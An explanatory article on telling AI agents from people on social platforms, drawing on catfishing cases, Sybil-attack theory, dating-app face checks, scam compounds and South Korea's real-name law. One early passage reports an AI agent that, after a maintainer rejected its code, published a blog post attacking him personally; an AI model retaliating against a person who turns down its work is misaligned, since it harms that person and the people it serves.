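# What catfishing and identity verification teach about telling AI agents from people on social platforms

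## What can a platform check about who is behind an account?

People can open an account on a social platform with little more than an email address or a phone number. Other users see only what the account holder chooses to show, such as a name, some photographs, and a few lines about a job or a town. Most people describe themselves more or less truthfully, but some pose as someone else. For two decades, platforms have tried to stop impostors by requiring legal names, checking identity documents, adding badges to profiles, and comparing users' faces with their profile photos. With AI, there are now also accounts that may post messages without a person writing each one.

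In catfishing, the best-known deception of this sort, somebody uses a false persona online to draw another person into a relationship they believe is real. The Oxford Advanced Learner's Dictionary's *catfish* entry ties the verb to tricking somebody into an online relationship, while Merriam-Webster's covers anyone who sets up a false profile to deceive. The narrower sense is more useful here because the false relationship distinguishes a catfish from a spammer.

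A bot is an account that software operates. Many bot accounts disclose this, and X's *About automated account labels* mentions some that help people find vaccine appointments or warn them of disasters. A sock puppet is an account whose operator pretends to be a different, invented person, often to make an opinion look more popular than it is. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) rightly treats sock puppets and bot attacks as different problems, because a person can run sock puppets by hand and a bot account can disclose that it is automated.

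An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that can run an account, hold conversations and take actions with little or no human direction. DiResta's *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online* describes an agent called MJ Rathbun that offered code to matplotlib, a popular charting program. After the maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking him personally, and its human operator proved hard to find.

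*Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2013) defines privacy terms for the engineers who design internet standards. A person is anonymous when an observer cannot pick them out from a set of other people. Anonymity therefore depends on the observer. A forum member may be anonymous to readers but not to the company that holds her phone number. A pseudonym is a name someone adopts in one setting, unconnected to the names others know them by. Linkability is whether an observer can tell that two accounts or visits belong to the same person. A woman who writes about her illness under one pseudonym and about her job under another relies on nobody linking the two, even if neither leads to her legal name.

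### Five claims behind one word

"Verified" can mean different things, sometimes on the same platform. For its paid badge, Meta Verified, Meta asks for a government document that matches the name and photo on the profile. In July 2026 the company also announced a free badge. According to Meta's *Introducing Facebook Verified* (2026), an adult user in good standing records a short video selfie, and the company compares it with the photos already on the profile, without checking a document. The trade news site PPC Land explains that the paid badge concerns whether an account belongs to a named business or public identity, while the free one concerns whether a human completed a face check. A buyer on Facebook Marketplace therefore can't tell from the free badge whether the seller's name is real. Meta also warns that the badge doesn't guarantee trustworthiness.

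Tinder uses one video selfie to check three things. Tinder's *Face Check scan* explains that the software first looks for signs that someone altered the video or that no live person was in front of the camera. It then compares the face with the profile photos. Finally, it turns the geometry of the face into a number, which Tinder calls a FaceVector, and compares it with those of other accounts to see whether another profile is using the same face. These checks don't establish the person's name. Biometric Update's *Face liveness detection mandatory for new Tinder users in California, Canada* reports that Tinder has a separate ID Check, which checks age and identity against a government document.

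The liveness check is the part of the process that tests for a live person. *Explaining liveness detection* (Rijo, 2026) defines liveness detection as the techniques for deciding whether a face, finger or voice belongs to a living person physically at the sensor, rather than to something like a photograph. A platform can use this check without the rest of the process. X began doing so in October 2026, only for accounts whose activity looks automated (Hutchinson, 2026, *X adds liveness check to counter bots*). The user sends a selfie video or uses Face ID or Touch ID, Apple's face and fingerprint readers. X also plans to accept a wave of the hand.

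Platforms rely on operators to disclose whether software runs an account. X's *Developer Agreement* requires operators of bots that use its programming interface to turn on an "automated" label, say in the bot's profile who operates it, and link to an account that a human manages. An operator who wants to deceive people has a reason to ignore these rules, so the absence of a label is weak evidence that a human runs the account.

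| Claim | Deception it addresses | Usual check | What the check reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| This is the legal person named | Posing under a stolen or invented name | The platform compares a government document with the profile | Legal name, date of birth and the rest of the document, to the platform or its contractor |
| This person matches the photos | Stolen or invented pictures | The platform compares a video selfie with the profile photos | A measurement of the face, but no name |
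| This person has only one account | Sock puppets, and banned users who come back | The platform compares a face, document or phone number with those of all other accounts | Which accounts belong to the same person |
| A living person is present now | A photograph, recording or program in place of a person | Selfie video, hand movement, or the phone's own face or fingerprint reader | A video of the user, or only the phone's "yes" |
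| This account is or is not automated | Bots and AI agents that pass as people | The operator's own label, or the platform's analysis of behaviour | The operator's account, or a record of the account's activity |

These claims are largely independent. DiResta describes a man who gave an agent access to his WhatsApp account, and the agent then answered for him in a group chat. The account was his, he was a real person, and he might have passed a liveness check that morning. Only the claim about automation was in doubt. The claims also stay valid for different lengths of time. A legal name holds for years, but a liveness check covers one moment and establishes very little about a message that arrives an hour later.

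DiResta concludes from such distinctions that people should be able to prove the narrowest claim a situation requires. A digital ID establishes someone's legal identity, while a digital personhood credential would prove only that its holder is a person.

### Why one person can look like many

It is hard for a platform to establish that a person has only one account. In a Sybil attack, one party runs many accounts that pass as different people. In *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper from Microsoft Research, John Douceur proved that without a trusted authority to certify identities, one party can always appear as many, except under conditions that no large system meets.

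Douceur was writing about computer networks in which machines have no information about each other except the messages they exchange. If nobody can vouch for two correspondents, a machine can check that they are distinct only by setting a task that one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within a time limit. The puzzles have to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so an attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can pass as ρ participants.

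That is the good case, in which everyone takes the test at the same time. If the tests happen one after another, the attacker can solve one puzzle, then use the same computer to solve the next under a new name, without limit.

Asking existing members to vouch for newcomers does not fix the scheme. If a newcomer needs *q* vouchers, an attacker who already has *q* false identities in the network can use them to admit any number of others. If the |*C*| honest members do not coordinate when they run their tests, even a weak attacker can obtain about |*C*|/*q* identities by presenting a different one to each group of *q* members. With 1,000 honest members and ten required vouchers, the attacker can obtain about 100 identities.

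A system can avoid this problem by relying on an authority, and Douceur points out that systems often do so without their designers realizing it. A network that tells machines apart by their internet addresses relies on the organizations that assign those addresses, and a change in how they assign them can undo the network's security. Social platforms had this problem with phone numbers, which were harder to get than email addresses until, as DiResta notes, virtual numbers became available.

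A platform has the authority the theorem calls for over accounts, which it can refuse or delete, but it has no register of people. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) cites Meta's own estimates that roughly one in ten of its monthly active accounts are duplicates and roughly one in twenty-five are false. To do better, a company must use someone else's register, such as a government's, or build its own, as Tinder does with faces. Like puzzles set one after another, a liveness check alone is not enough, because a worker can pass it for one profile on Monday and another on Tuesday unless someone keeps a record of who has already passed.

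That memory creates the privacy problem. But Douceur's result requires only an authority that can certify people as distinct. The authority does not need to know what those people do afterwards, and the more private designs all try to keep it from finding out.

### A test for mass surveillance

Cooper and colleagues define surveillance as the observation or monitoring of a person's communications or activities, and they add that the mere possibility of it can be enough to make people censor themselves. They list identification and correlation as further threats. Identification ties information to a particular individual, and correlation combines scattered pieces of information about one. Stored records are a danger of their own, since whoever breaks into them gains the same powers as whoever collected them. Applied to accounts, these concerns come down to three questions:

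- Who can connect an account to a legal name?
- Who can connect one person's accounts across sites?
- Does anyone keep the records for everyone, or only for suspects?

A scheme amounts to mass surveillance when some party can connect accounts to names, or to each other across sites, and keeps the records to do so for everyone, suspected or not. Connecting accounts across sites counts even when no names are involved, because one connection tends to lead to the other. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a site that does not know who its visitors are but identifies them by matching its logs with those of a site that does.

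By this test, Tinder's Face Check comes closer to mass surveillance than Meta's paid badge in regions where every user must take it, even though it involves no name. Meta collects legal names and identity documents such as passports, but only from people who choose to subscribe. Tinder keeps Face Check's facial data for the life of the account and normally deletes it within 30 days of closure, but it keeps two still images from the video for 90 days after closure, or for a year if it banned the user. It may also share the data with other dating services owned by its parent company, Match Group, where the law allows. X requires liveness checks only from accounts it suspects, which counts in its favour, but it has to monitor everyone's activity to find them.

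### One profile, three impersonators

A dating profile might present "Elena", 33, who owns a beauty business and has posted several flattering pictures. Research on romance scams describes similar details. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders of romance scams. One was a trafficking survivor whose persona was a successful woman in her thirties in the beauty industry, a trade most men would not ask many questions about. In *'This is me, very pretty'*, Se and Jensen (2026) describe a chat they saw in an office that Cambodian police had raided. The alleged scammer gave an age of 33 and sent the target a picture of a young woman. Notes on one monitor in the office held scripts in more than 20 European languages.

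Elena might be a married man with stolen photos, a worker who runs forty such profiles, or an AI agent. If none of them uses someone else's document or face to pass a check, the five checks give the following results.

| Check | Married man | Worker with forty profiles | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal name | Catches him | Catches him | Catches it: it has no document |
| Photo match | Catches him | Catches him | Catches it: it has no face to show |
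| One account per person | Misses him | Catches him from the second profile on | Catches it only if its operator already has an account |
| Liveness | Misses him | Misses him, forty times | Catches it at the moment of the check |
| Automation | Misses him | Misses him if he types the messages himself | Catches it if the operator admits it or its behaviour gives it away |

The photo match works well in theory and doesn't require a name. But it catches the married man only because he stole the pictures. If he had used his own face and first name and just not mentioned his wife, he would pass all five checks, because none of the claims is about marriage.

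The worker's employer can pay to get around these checks. Gressel and colleagues found that scam operations often set up profiles with bought identities at $70 to $100 each, so forty would cost $2,800 to $4,000. For the rare video call, they use deepfake tools or a brief stand-in. If the profile shows the stand-in's own pictures, the stand-in could also record the selfie and pass both the photo match and the liveness check. Comparing faces across accounts would still limit the operation to one profile per stand-in, so this check hurts such a business most.

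The agent's operator can more simply pass the liveness check in person, then hand the account back to the program. Elena's match is unlikely to notice the change, because people are poor at recognising AI in conversation. The distinction between worker and agent is also no longer sharp. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigated scam compounds with the Associated Press, examined software that scammers use to manage chats on 15 platforms and send AI-written replies. A worker who glances at each reply before it goes out is alive, present and, in some sense, in charge of the account. X's label can only be on or off, and it is hard to say which would be accurate for that account.

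## How did catfish succeed, and what exposed them?

The married man with stolen photos is the oldest kind of impostor who might be behind a profile like Elena's. Journalists and amateur investigators have unmasked people like him since the 1980s, and five of their cases are detailed enough to show what made the persona believable, how long it lasted and what evidence exposed it. The impostors in these cases were not all men, and some had motives other than romance.

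### Five people who did not exist

Joan Sue Greene was a regular on CompuServe, a subscription network with text chat channels. She presented herself as a New York neuropsychologist in her late twenties who was mute, disfigured and in a wheelchair after a crash with a drunk driver. *The Strange Case of the Electronic Lover* (Van Gelder, 1985) recounts how Joan became a friend and confidante to dozens of women over about two years. They then learned that a male psychiatrist in his early fifties, whom the article calls Alex, had been posing as her.

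Joan's injuries gave Alex an excuse to avoid phone calls and meetings, since they had left her mute and ashamed of her face. Alex also gave Joan a husband, a police officer who occasionally came online, and more than 30 regulars attended the couple's online wedding reception. Friends received real postcards from the honeymoon in Cyprus. When one friend was confined to bed, Joan sent her a laptop. Joan also warned newcomers about impostors and set up a group to confront them.

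Debbie Swenson, a housewife, wrote the blog of Kaycee Nicole, a fictional 19-year-old in Kansas with leukaemia. According to Now I Know's *Münchausen by Internet*, Swenson's daughter had invented the character, and Swenson adopted it when she found out. Swenson also posed as Kaycee's mother. A New York Times reporter interviewed "Kaycee" by phone in 2000 for an article about students and their computers; the voice was presumably Swenson's. The South China Morning Post's *Web community fooled by cancer victim hoax* reports that Randall van der Woning, a Canadian in Hong Kong, ran Kaycee's website for nearly a year and spent hours talking to her. In May 2001, about two years after the persona first appeared, Swenson called him in tears to say that Kaycee had died. She confessed within the week.

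Tom MacMaster, an American graduate student in Edinburgh, wrote the blog *A Gay Girl in Damascus* as Amina Arraf, a fictional Syrian-American who wrote about love and politics during the 2011 protests against Bashar al-Assad. The blog was famous for only a few months, but NPR's *Gay Girl In Damascus Turns Out To Be An American Man* (2011) found people who had been in touch with Amina for as long as five years. One woman had exchanged about 500 emails with her in six months. On June 6 a supposed cousin posted that the police had seized Amina, and MacMaster admitted the hoax six days later.

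The documentary *Catfish* (2010) gave catfishing its name. It follows Nev Schulman, a New York photographer who began corresponding with an eight-year-old painter called Abby and then fell for her 19-year-old half-sister, Megan. Abby's mother, Angela Wesselman, was writing as both girls. She had also created profiles for at least 21 of Megan's relatives and friends because, she said in *'Catfish's' Angela Wesselman Speaks Out* (Berman, Deutsch and Sher, 2010), a person with only one friend on Facebook would not have looked normal. The correspondence lasted about nine months and ran to more than 1,500 messages.

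Naya Tuiasosopo, a church musician then known as Ronaiah, invented Lennay Kekua, the supposed girlfriend of Manti Te'o, a star football player at the University of Notre Dame whom Tuiasosopo had met. In the autumn of 2012, the American sports press repeatedly reported that Kekua had survived a car crash, then died of leukaemia within hours or days of Te'o's grandmother's death. Burke and Dickey (2013), in *Manti Te'o's Dead Girlfriend, The Most Heartbreaking And Inspirational Story*, reported that Kekua had never existed.

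How long that relationship lasted is unclear. Burke and Dickey traced the first public contact to a tweet in October 2011. Te'o dated their contact earlier, to a Facebook exchange in his sophomore year, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *There is no way I could be a part of this* (2013). According to Salon (2013), he also said that he saw only a "black box" when he tried video calls, and that Lennay cancelled or sent other people when he arranged to meet her.

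### What kept the personas believable

Three of the five personas were seriously ill or injured, and a fourth lived under a dictatorship. Such circumstances explain why nobody can visit and make it feel cruel to ask again. Pamela Bowen, a newspaper editor who knew Joan online, suggested Joan's story to another editor but urged him to have somebody interview Joan in person. Bowen told Van Gelder that she had felt guilty about doubting a disabled woman.

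The invented relatives corroborated the story. A brother called Koa told Te'o that Lennay had died, and a sister later thanked Notre Dame fans on Twitter for their condolences. Scientific American's *Catfishing* lists such fictitious networks, along with fake photos and biographies, as catfishers' usual tools.

Phone calls did surprisingly little to protect targets, and each call left them more certain than before. Te'o, Schulman and van der Woning all spoke by phone to the women they believed were real. Joan, who supposedly could not speak, took a few calls and made yelps and moans. A call confirms that someone is on the line, which the targets already believed, but most people have no way to tell whether the voice belongs to the person in the photographs.

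People also took the amount of work involved as evidence that someone was real. When a user of the community site MetaFilter raised doubts about Kaycee in acridrabbit's *Is it possible that Kaycee did not exist?* (2001), the site's owner replied that the hoax seemed too elaborate, since someone would have had to write hundreds of posts as several different people for almost a year without slipping up. Another user found Kaycee's blog too emotional to be fake. A friend of Tuiasosopo reasoned similarly about Lennay and concluded that Te'o must have been in on it. The argument was wrong about Kaycee, though it has some force because most people would not go to such trouble for so little reward. It would be useless against a program, because tedium doesn't deter one.

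### How the personas came apart

Investigators found the truth most directly through pictures, because each one showed a real woman. A reverse image search looks for web pages that contain the same picture or a similar one. Tuiasosopo had altered most of Lennay's photos in ways that hindered such searches, but Burke and Dickey ran every image they could find through them until some led to a woman in California, whom they call Reba and who had never met Te'o.

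One of those photos also linked the persona to Tuiasosopo. It showed Reba holding a sign that read "MSMK", and to her knowledge it had never been online. She had sent it only to Tuiasosopo, an old classmate, who asked her for it in December 2012 and said it was to cheer up a cousin who had been in a car accident. A persona who stays in touch for months needs new pictures, and in this case they could come only from the woman in the old ones.

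The people investigating Kaycee identified the woman in her photos without image search. One photo showed a school mascot and the number 10 on a basketball jersey. They used the mascot and the Swensons' home town to find the school, looked up number 10 on its 1999 team and typed the player's name into Google. The first result was her profile at the college where she now played, with a photo of the woman presented as "Kaycee". In Amina's case, the Guardian published a supposed portrait of the blogger, and friends of Jelena Lecic, a Londoner, recognised Lecic in it, according to the Associated Press (2011). Megan's exposure began when Schulman and the filmmakers found a YouTube recording nearly identical to a song she had sent as her own, ABC News reported in 2011.

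The next step was to check records. Burke and Dickey found no death record, obituary, accident report or Stanford enrolment for Lennay. Reporters looking for Amina found no trace of her or her parents in the American states where she claimed to have lived. Someone phoned the hospital where Joan was supposedly being treated and learned that it had no such patient. But a missing record is weaker evidence than it looks. A MetaFilter user who searched a newspaper database for Kaycee's obituary pointed out that it covered mostly large papers, so finding nothing meant little.

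Kaycee, Amina and Lennay drew this kind of scrutiny only after their creators tried to get rid of them by faking a death or an arrest. Deaths and arrests leave records, and they attract strangers who care about the facts and have no friendship to lose. Alex also considered killing Joan off, but decided against it when he saw how upset her friends were during a supposed illness. He introduced himself to them as her colleague instead. Tuiasosopo brought Lennay back after killing her off. On December 6, 2012, nearly three months after her supposed death, Te'o answered a call from her old number and heard her voice telling him she was alive, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Manti Te'o* (2013). He and his parents informed Notre Dame before the end of the month.

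Amina's logins and photos also left traces. The editor of a website that had carried her early posts noticed that her internet address was in Edinburgh. Amina explained that she used a proxy, a server that hides where a person's traffic starts, as a dissident in Damascus might. The editor later checked the logs and found that all 135 of Amina's logins had come from Edinburgh. NPR compared the data embedded in photos Amina had sent to a friend with the data in pictures MacMaster's wife had posted in 2008, and the time stamps and camera settings matched.

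These methods could hurt bystanders. MetaFilter's owner published the internet address from one of "Debbie's" emails, which pointed to a provider in Peabody, Kansas, where Swenson lived. In the discussion that followed *The Kaycee Nicole (Swensen) Faq* (bonzo, 2001), one user complained that the site had no respect for privacy, and others answered that a hoaxer had no claim to privacy. In the same thread, an investigator apologised to a woman he had wrongly suggested as the source of Kaycee's pictures. A platform that checks millions of accounts would make such mistakes more often, and it would have no public thread in which to apologise for them.

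Meeting face to face settled only one of these five cases, Schulman's, although it is the usual advice. Already suspicious, he drove to Michigan and found Wesselman at home but no Megan. (Some critics doubt that the filmmakers were as surprised as the film suggests.) In other cases, people assumed that someone else had met the person. One MetaFilter user thought too many people had met Kaycee for her to be fake, but nobody had met her. When the Committee to Protect Journalists asked Amina's contacts in Syria, it learned that none had ever seen her, according to its *Beyond the Amina hoax* (2011). On CompuServe, the only person who claimed to have seen Joan was Alex, the man posing as her.

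Acquaintances who compared notes could expose a catfish when no single target could. Time's *Heartbreak in Cyberspace* reports that three women on the WELL, an early online community with about 8,000 members, discovered in a women-only forum that they had all been involved with the same man, and they warned everyone else. The family of an earlier Tuiasosopo target became suspicious after about a month because they could never reach Lennay by phone and found Tuiasosopo wherever they expected to find her.

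That family had noticed the basic weakness of a human impostor, who has only one body. Tuiasosopo could imitate a voice but couldn't appear on camera as Reba. MacMaster logged in from Edinburgh, where he actually was. An impostor's hours are limited too. Alex, on a network that charged $6 an hour, spent enough time as Joan to deceive dozens of people, and a psychologist who knew the group estimated that at least 15 of them were badly hurt. He could hardly have done the same to 15,000. Finally, four of the five impostors relied on pictures of other people, whose friends could recognize them.

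These catfish were all exposed, so their cases can't show how often others go undetected. The British radio presenter Kirat Assi spent nearly ten years in contact with the persona "Bobby Jandu" before she discovered that her cousin was behind it. Discovery didn't always end the deception, since some of Joan's casual acquaintances worked out the truth months before her close friends would listen.

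### Loneliness, curiosity and money

The impostor does not ask the target for money in any of these accounts. Alex found that women told him things when he posed as Joan that his female patients held back. Wesselman had received unkind comments when she posted her paintings online under her own name, then found that people were much nicer when she posed as an eight-year-old. MacMaster claimed to be explaining the Middle East to Western readers. Tuiasosopo, who has since come out as a transgender woman, created Lennay while coming to terms with her gender dysphoria, according to KVIA. Swenson said she had based Kaycee on three people she knew who had died of cancer, but never explained why she invented her. The FBI briefly looked into Swenson's case and concluded that it would be hard to prove a crime.

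The limited research on motives supports this. *It's not about money* (2018), by the psychologist Eric Vanman, describes interviews with 27 self-identified catfish. Loneliness was mentioned by 41%, unhappiness with their looks by about a third, and a wish to escape by more than two-thirds. Some had used the persona to explore their sexuality or gender. Each of the 27 volunteers accounts for nearly four percentage points, and professional swindlers have little reason to answer a psychologist's advertisement. The study therefore helps explain people like Wesselman, but it can't establish what share of fake profiles they run.

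The difference in motive matters for verification. A lonely impostor usually wants the relationship to continue and may have no second identity to use if a check fails. A fraudster uses the relationship to make money and can buy another profile after a failed check. Some lonely impostors also have a fair claim to a pseudonym. For example, a person exploring their gender under a new name doesn't deceive anyone merely by using it. Van Gelder drew the line where the experiment begins to abuse other people's trust.

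In 2024 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 17,900 complaints of romance and confidence fraud, with reported losses of $672 million. That figure leaves out victims who never complained and many whose losses were recorded in other categories. In a common version of the scam, the catfish recommends a fake cryptocurrency investment, and the loss can then be counted as investment fraud, a category with $6.57 billion in reported losses that year. The US Treasury estimates that Americans lost at least $10 billion in 2024 to scam operations based in Southeast Asia, though not all of those scams involved romance.

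### From one impostor to a workforce

Much of that money goes to criminal groups that do on an industrial scale what Alex did as a hobby. They run scam compounds, guarded sites where workers, many of them trafficking victims, keep up conversations with strangers all day. In 2023 the UN human rights office cited credible estimates that such groups were forcing at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia to carry out online scams.

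A compound gets around most of the limits that gave the earlier impostors away. Workers on shifts can answer at hours when one person would be asleep. Scripts, like those Se and Jensen saw in the raided Cambodian office, keep the persona's story consistent and let one worker take over a conversation from another. If a target insists on seeing a face, the operation can have someone stand in briefly, as Gressel and colleagues describe. It can also commission new pictures of that person. Because these aren't copied from someone else, a reverse image search finds nothing, and nobody can recognise her own photos as Reba did.

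Acquaintances are also less help. Kaycee's readers could pool what they knew because they all read the same blog, and the women on the WELL could do the same on their shared forum. A compound's targets are scattered across countries and talk to its scammers in private messages, so each sees only one conversation and has nobody to compare it with. A company that can see all its accounts can much more easily notice that forty of them use the same story, at least until the conversations move to another app.

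Scam operators have to house, feed and guard their workers, pay for profiles and move the money they take, and police can raid their buildings. Every conversation therefore has a minimum cost, and a lonely target with modest savings may not be worth a week of a worker's time.

### What the dating apps built

None of the five personas started on a dating app, but dating apps have the most obvious reason to check whether a face is real. Bumble introduced photo verification in 2016. Users took a selfie copying a set pose, and the company compared it with their profile pictures. Tinder announced a similar check in 2020. Both later added optional document checks, and Tinder now requires a video selfie, called Face Check, in a growing number of places.

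To see what Face Check accomplishes, suppose Tuiasosopo had tried to open a Tinder account for Lennay somewhere the check is compulsory.

1. Tuiasosopo records a short video selfie in the app. The software looks for a live person and finds one, so the account passes the liveness check.
2. The software compares the face in the video with the profile photos, all of which show Reba. They don't match, and the attempt fails.
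3. If Tuiasosopo swaps in her own pictures, the photos match. The software then compares the measurements of her face with those from other accounts, which would reveal a second profile under another name.

The second step works where reverse image search struggled. Burke and Dickey had to find the originals of the altered photos, and then the woman in them. Tinder's software only has to establish that two faces differ, so altering the photos doesn't help the impostor, and nobody has to identify Reba. A document check would help if Lennay's supposed identity mattered to the person she was talking to, but it isn't needed to stop borrowed pictures.

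However, Tuiasosopo, like the married man who uses his own pictures, could have passed Face Check with her own face and still invented the crash, the leukaemia and the connection to Stanford. The check also covers only one service, and Te'o and Lennay talked mostly by phone.

In October 2025 Tinder reported that, where it had introduced Face Check, users' exposure to "bad actors" had fallen by about 60% and reports of bad actors by about 40%. These are big effects for a check that takes under a minute. Part of the fall is very likely real, because stolen photos are the easiest way to make a fake profile and Face Check blocks them. But Tinder chose the definition of a bad actor and gave percentages without the counts. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effect of Face Check from the effects of other changes Tinder made in the same period.

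If exposure to bad actors fell to 40% of its old level and reports fell to 60%, users filed 1.5 times as many reports per encounter as before. Perhaps the bad actors who remained behaved worse, or perhaps many reports concern problems a face check can't detect, such as a match being abusive or married.

In 2024, Bumble published figures for a different approach, a tool called Deception Detector that uses machine learning to look for fake profiles. The company said that user reports of spam, scams and fake accounts fell by 45% in the first two months, and that the tool had blocked 95% of the accounts identified as spam or scams. The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds because it leaves out fake accounts that nobody identified.

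Neither company's figures show how much less money people lost or how many scammers moved to a service with weaker checks. Reports are also a poor measure of successful deception, because users have to notice something before they can report it. In November 2012, for example, two months after Lennay's supposed death, Te'o was still posting messages to her account saying he missed her.

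## Did real-name rules and verified badges reduce impersonation and abuse?

Many platforms had real-name rules before they began comparing faces. These rules make users register or post under their legal or everyday name, on the theory that people lie less and behave better when somebody can find them. South Korea made such a rule national law in 2007, and within five years researchers, the media regulator and the Constitutional Court had all looked at the results. The law's supporters worried more about abuse than about impersonation, but a catfish would have had to pass the same identity check.

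### How Korean websites checked names

In 2004, South Korean legislators required people to enter their resident registration number, a national identification number, before posting on election-related websites, according to Caragliano's *Real Names and Responsible Speech*. Pressure for a broader law grew after several cases of online shaming. *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* (Cho, Kim and Acquisti, 2012) mentions a 2005 case in which a woman on the subway refused to clean up after her dog. A witness posted photographs of her, and within days strangers had identified her and were asking about her relatives. The broader law was meant to restrain people like these strangers, who had themselves destroyed her anonymity.

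The broader law took effect in July 2007, and the Constitutional Court of Korea struck it down in 2012. The court's decision, *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5, Paragraph 1, Sub-paragraph 2*, describes how it worked. The law at first covered web portals and sites for user-made content with at least 300,000 daily users, and news sites with at least 200,000. These sites had to verify people's identities before letting them post. Most paid a credit rating agency to do this, using the person's name and a registration number, mobile phone number or credit card number. Readers still saw only a nickname if the site allowed nicknames. The site had to keep the identity record until six months after the post came down, or forever if it never came down. A site that ignored an order to comply risked a fine of up to 30 million won.

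A check of this kind can confirm that a name and number match, but not that the person typing them is their owner. The court noted that someone who used another person's name and registration number would be as hard to trace as before. Tuiasosopo could not have registered as Lennay Kekua, who had no number, but could have registered under her own name and chosen "Lennay" as a nickname.

In 2009 the government extended the law to any site with more than 100,000 daily users, and the number of sites covered rose from 37 to 153. The regulator, the Korea Communications Commission, exempted blogs, personal homepages and social networks because it considered them private. Google refused to check names on the Korean version of YouTube and switched off uploads and comments there instead. Users got around this by changing their country setting, and the regulator decided not to punish Google. Korean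 competitors, which had paid for the checks, complained that this was unfair.

### Did Koreans write fewer abusive comments?

The best-known figure comes from the regulator. Malicious comments made up 13.9% of messages on internet forums in 2007, and that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about one-fifteenth, in 2008, according to an article quoted in Global Voices' *South Korea*. Critics of real-name rules have cited the figure ever since, but it compares only two years and doesn't show what would have happened without the law. If abuse would otherwise have risen quickly, the law did more than the figure suggests.

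To deal with this problem, Cho and colleagues collected posts from two discussion forums subject to the law. One, on a large portal, displayed nicknames and supplied about two million posts from 2005 to 2010. The other belonged to a newspaper and had always displayed real names. They counted posts that contained any of 34 swearwords, or any of 52 slanderous expressions such as vulgar nicknames for the president. They compared the periods before and after the law with the same periods a year earlier, when no law had changed.

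The share of posts on the nickname forum that contained a swearword fell from 5.2% in the 60 days before the law to 3.7% in the 60 days after it. Around the same date in 2006, the share had risen from 6.0% to 6.7%. On the newspaper forum, where readers could already see everyone's name, the share was 4.7% both before and after the law. If the nickname forum's share would have risen in 2007 as it did in 2006, the law reduced it by about two percentage points, which is a large drop from 5.2%.

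The share of posts with swearwords stayed lower for at least six months, but a politician targeted by those posts would not have noticed any benefit. Posting on the forum more than doubled over that period, in an election year, so the average number of posts with swearwords rose from 1,025 to 1,351 a month.

It's harder to establish whose behavior changed. In the totals, swearing fell most, proportionally, among people who posted more than 15 times a month. The share of their posts with swearwords halved, from 2.1% to 1.0%, while among people who posted once it fell only from 19.0% to 16.1%. But when Cho and colleagues followed individuals, the pattern reversed. Among people who had sworn in the month before the law, the lightest users became about 30% less likely to swear again, while the heaviest users became more likely to.

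Both results can be right, because the second analysis recorded only whether a person swore again, not how often. A man who cut back from twenty abusive posts to one would reduce the total amount of abuse but still count as a repeat offender. A light user who left the forum would count as reformed, and the lightest users did become less likely to post anything after the law. Overall, 32% of the people who had sworn before the law swore again in the following month, compared with 30% in the comparison group from 2006. Poynter (2012) quotes the researchers as finding a significant effect in the aggregate but none on a particular user's behaviour.

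Later evidence is less favourable to the law. By the general election of April 2012, the regulator had announced that it would drop the rule, and some news sites had already stopped checking names. Cho and Kwon (2015), in *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming*, collected 13,219 political comments from 26 sites during the two-week campaign. On sites that still checked identities, 18.1% of comments contained swearing or name-calling, compared with 11.5% on sites that didn't. This difference alone doesn't show that the check made people ruder.

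Only five of the 26 sites still ran real-name checks. On those five, people who posted ten or more comments wrote almost half of all comments, compared with about a fifth on the other sites. Cho and Kwon matched commenters by how much they wrote and still found more abuse under the law, but this matching can't remove differences in the kind of reader each site attracted.

Caragliano summarises other studies with similarly mixed results. One found that moderators at the two biggest portals deleted about 5% of posts both before and after the law. Others found less participation and fewer violent comments at first, but no long-term change. The researchers agreed that the law failed to stop people spreading wild and unfounded claims. A list of swearwords would miss such claims, because people can defame someone in polite language.

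Choi, Choi and Lee (2012), in *Freedom of expression and the verification of identity policy in Korea*, studied the public debate and a survey and call the policy a partial success, partly because it kept public support despite its possible harm to free expression. That support matters in a democracy, but it doesn't show that the policy worked. The evidence on behaviour supports a narrower conclusion than theirs, that the law probably reduced swearing on one large forum for some months. Nobody has shown a lasting improvement across the country.

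China's more recent rules also had different effects on piracy and information quality. Li and Hui's study of anonymity and piracy analysed 1.9 million posts on three Chinese forums around the introduction of a real-name rule in June 2017. Piracy fell briefly, then rose above its earlier level. *User Anonymity and Information Quality of Social Media* compares two Chinese investment platforms that introduced name checks at different times, and reports that information quality improved on the one that had adopted them.

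### The leak and the two rulings

In 2011 hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users from SK Communications, which ran the social network Cyworld. South Korea had about 49 million people. Most large Korean sites had already verified identities at sign-up before 2007, as Cho and colleagues point out, so the law was only one reason companies held so much data. But it obliged the sites it covered to keep checking and to store the results. Every leak of names and registration numbers also weakened the check, because an impostor could use them to register as someone else.

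Critics of the government also had to worry that the records could expose them to prosecution. Park Dae-sung, who wrote as "Minerva" on a portal's forum, published nearly 300 posts attacking economic policy and predicting the fall of the bank Lehman Brothers. Prosecutors charged him over the posts and sought up to five years in prison. A court acquitted him in April 2009, but the prospect of arrest and trial would still worry most bloggers.

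Three people who had tried to comment on YouTube and two news sites without identifying themselves challenged the law in the Constitutional Court, as did an online newspaper. The regulator argued that the law didn't restrict anonymity, because readers never saw the names, and that people had to identify themselves only if they chose to post in public. All eight judges ruled against the law on 23 August 2012 (Lee, 2012, *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*).

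The judges accepted that preventing abuse was a legitimate aim, and they rejected the claim that the check was censorship, because it applied regardless of what a person wanted to write. But they found that the law restricted too much speech for too little benefit. Police could usually trace an offender through an internet address, and victims could ask a site to remove a post or sue the person who wrote it. The law covered everyone who posted on most major sites, all year round, which the court said "treats citizens as if they are all potential wrongdoers". It shut out foreigners and overseas Koreans who had no registration number. It also drove users to foreign sites, and the regulator's own research showed no significant fall in defamatory or insulting posts.

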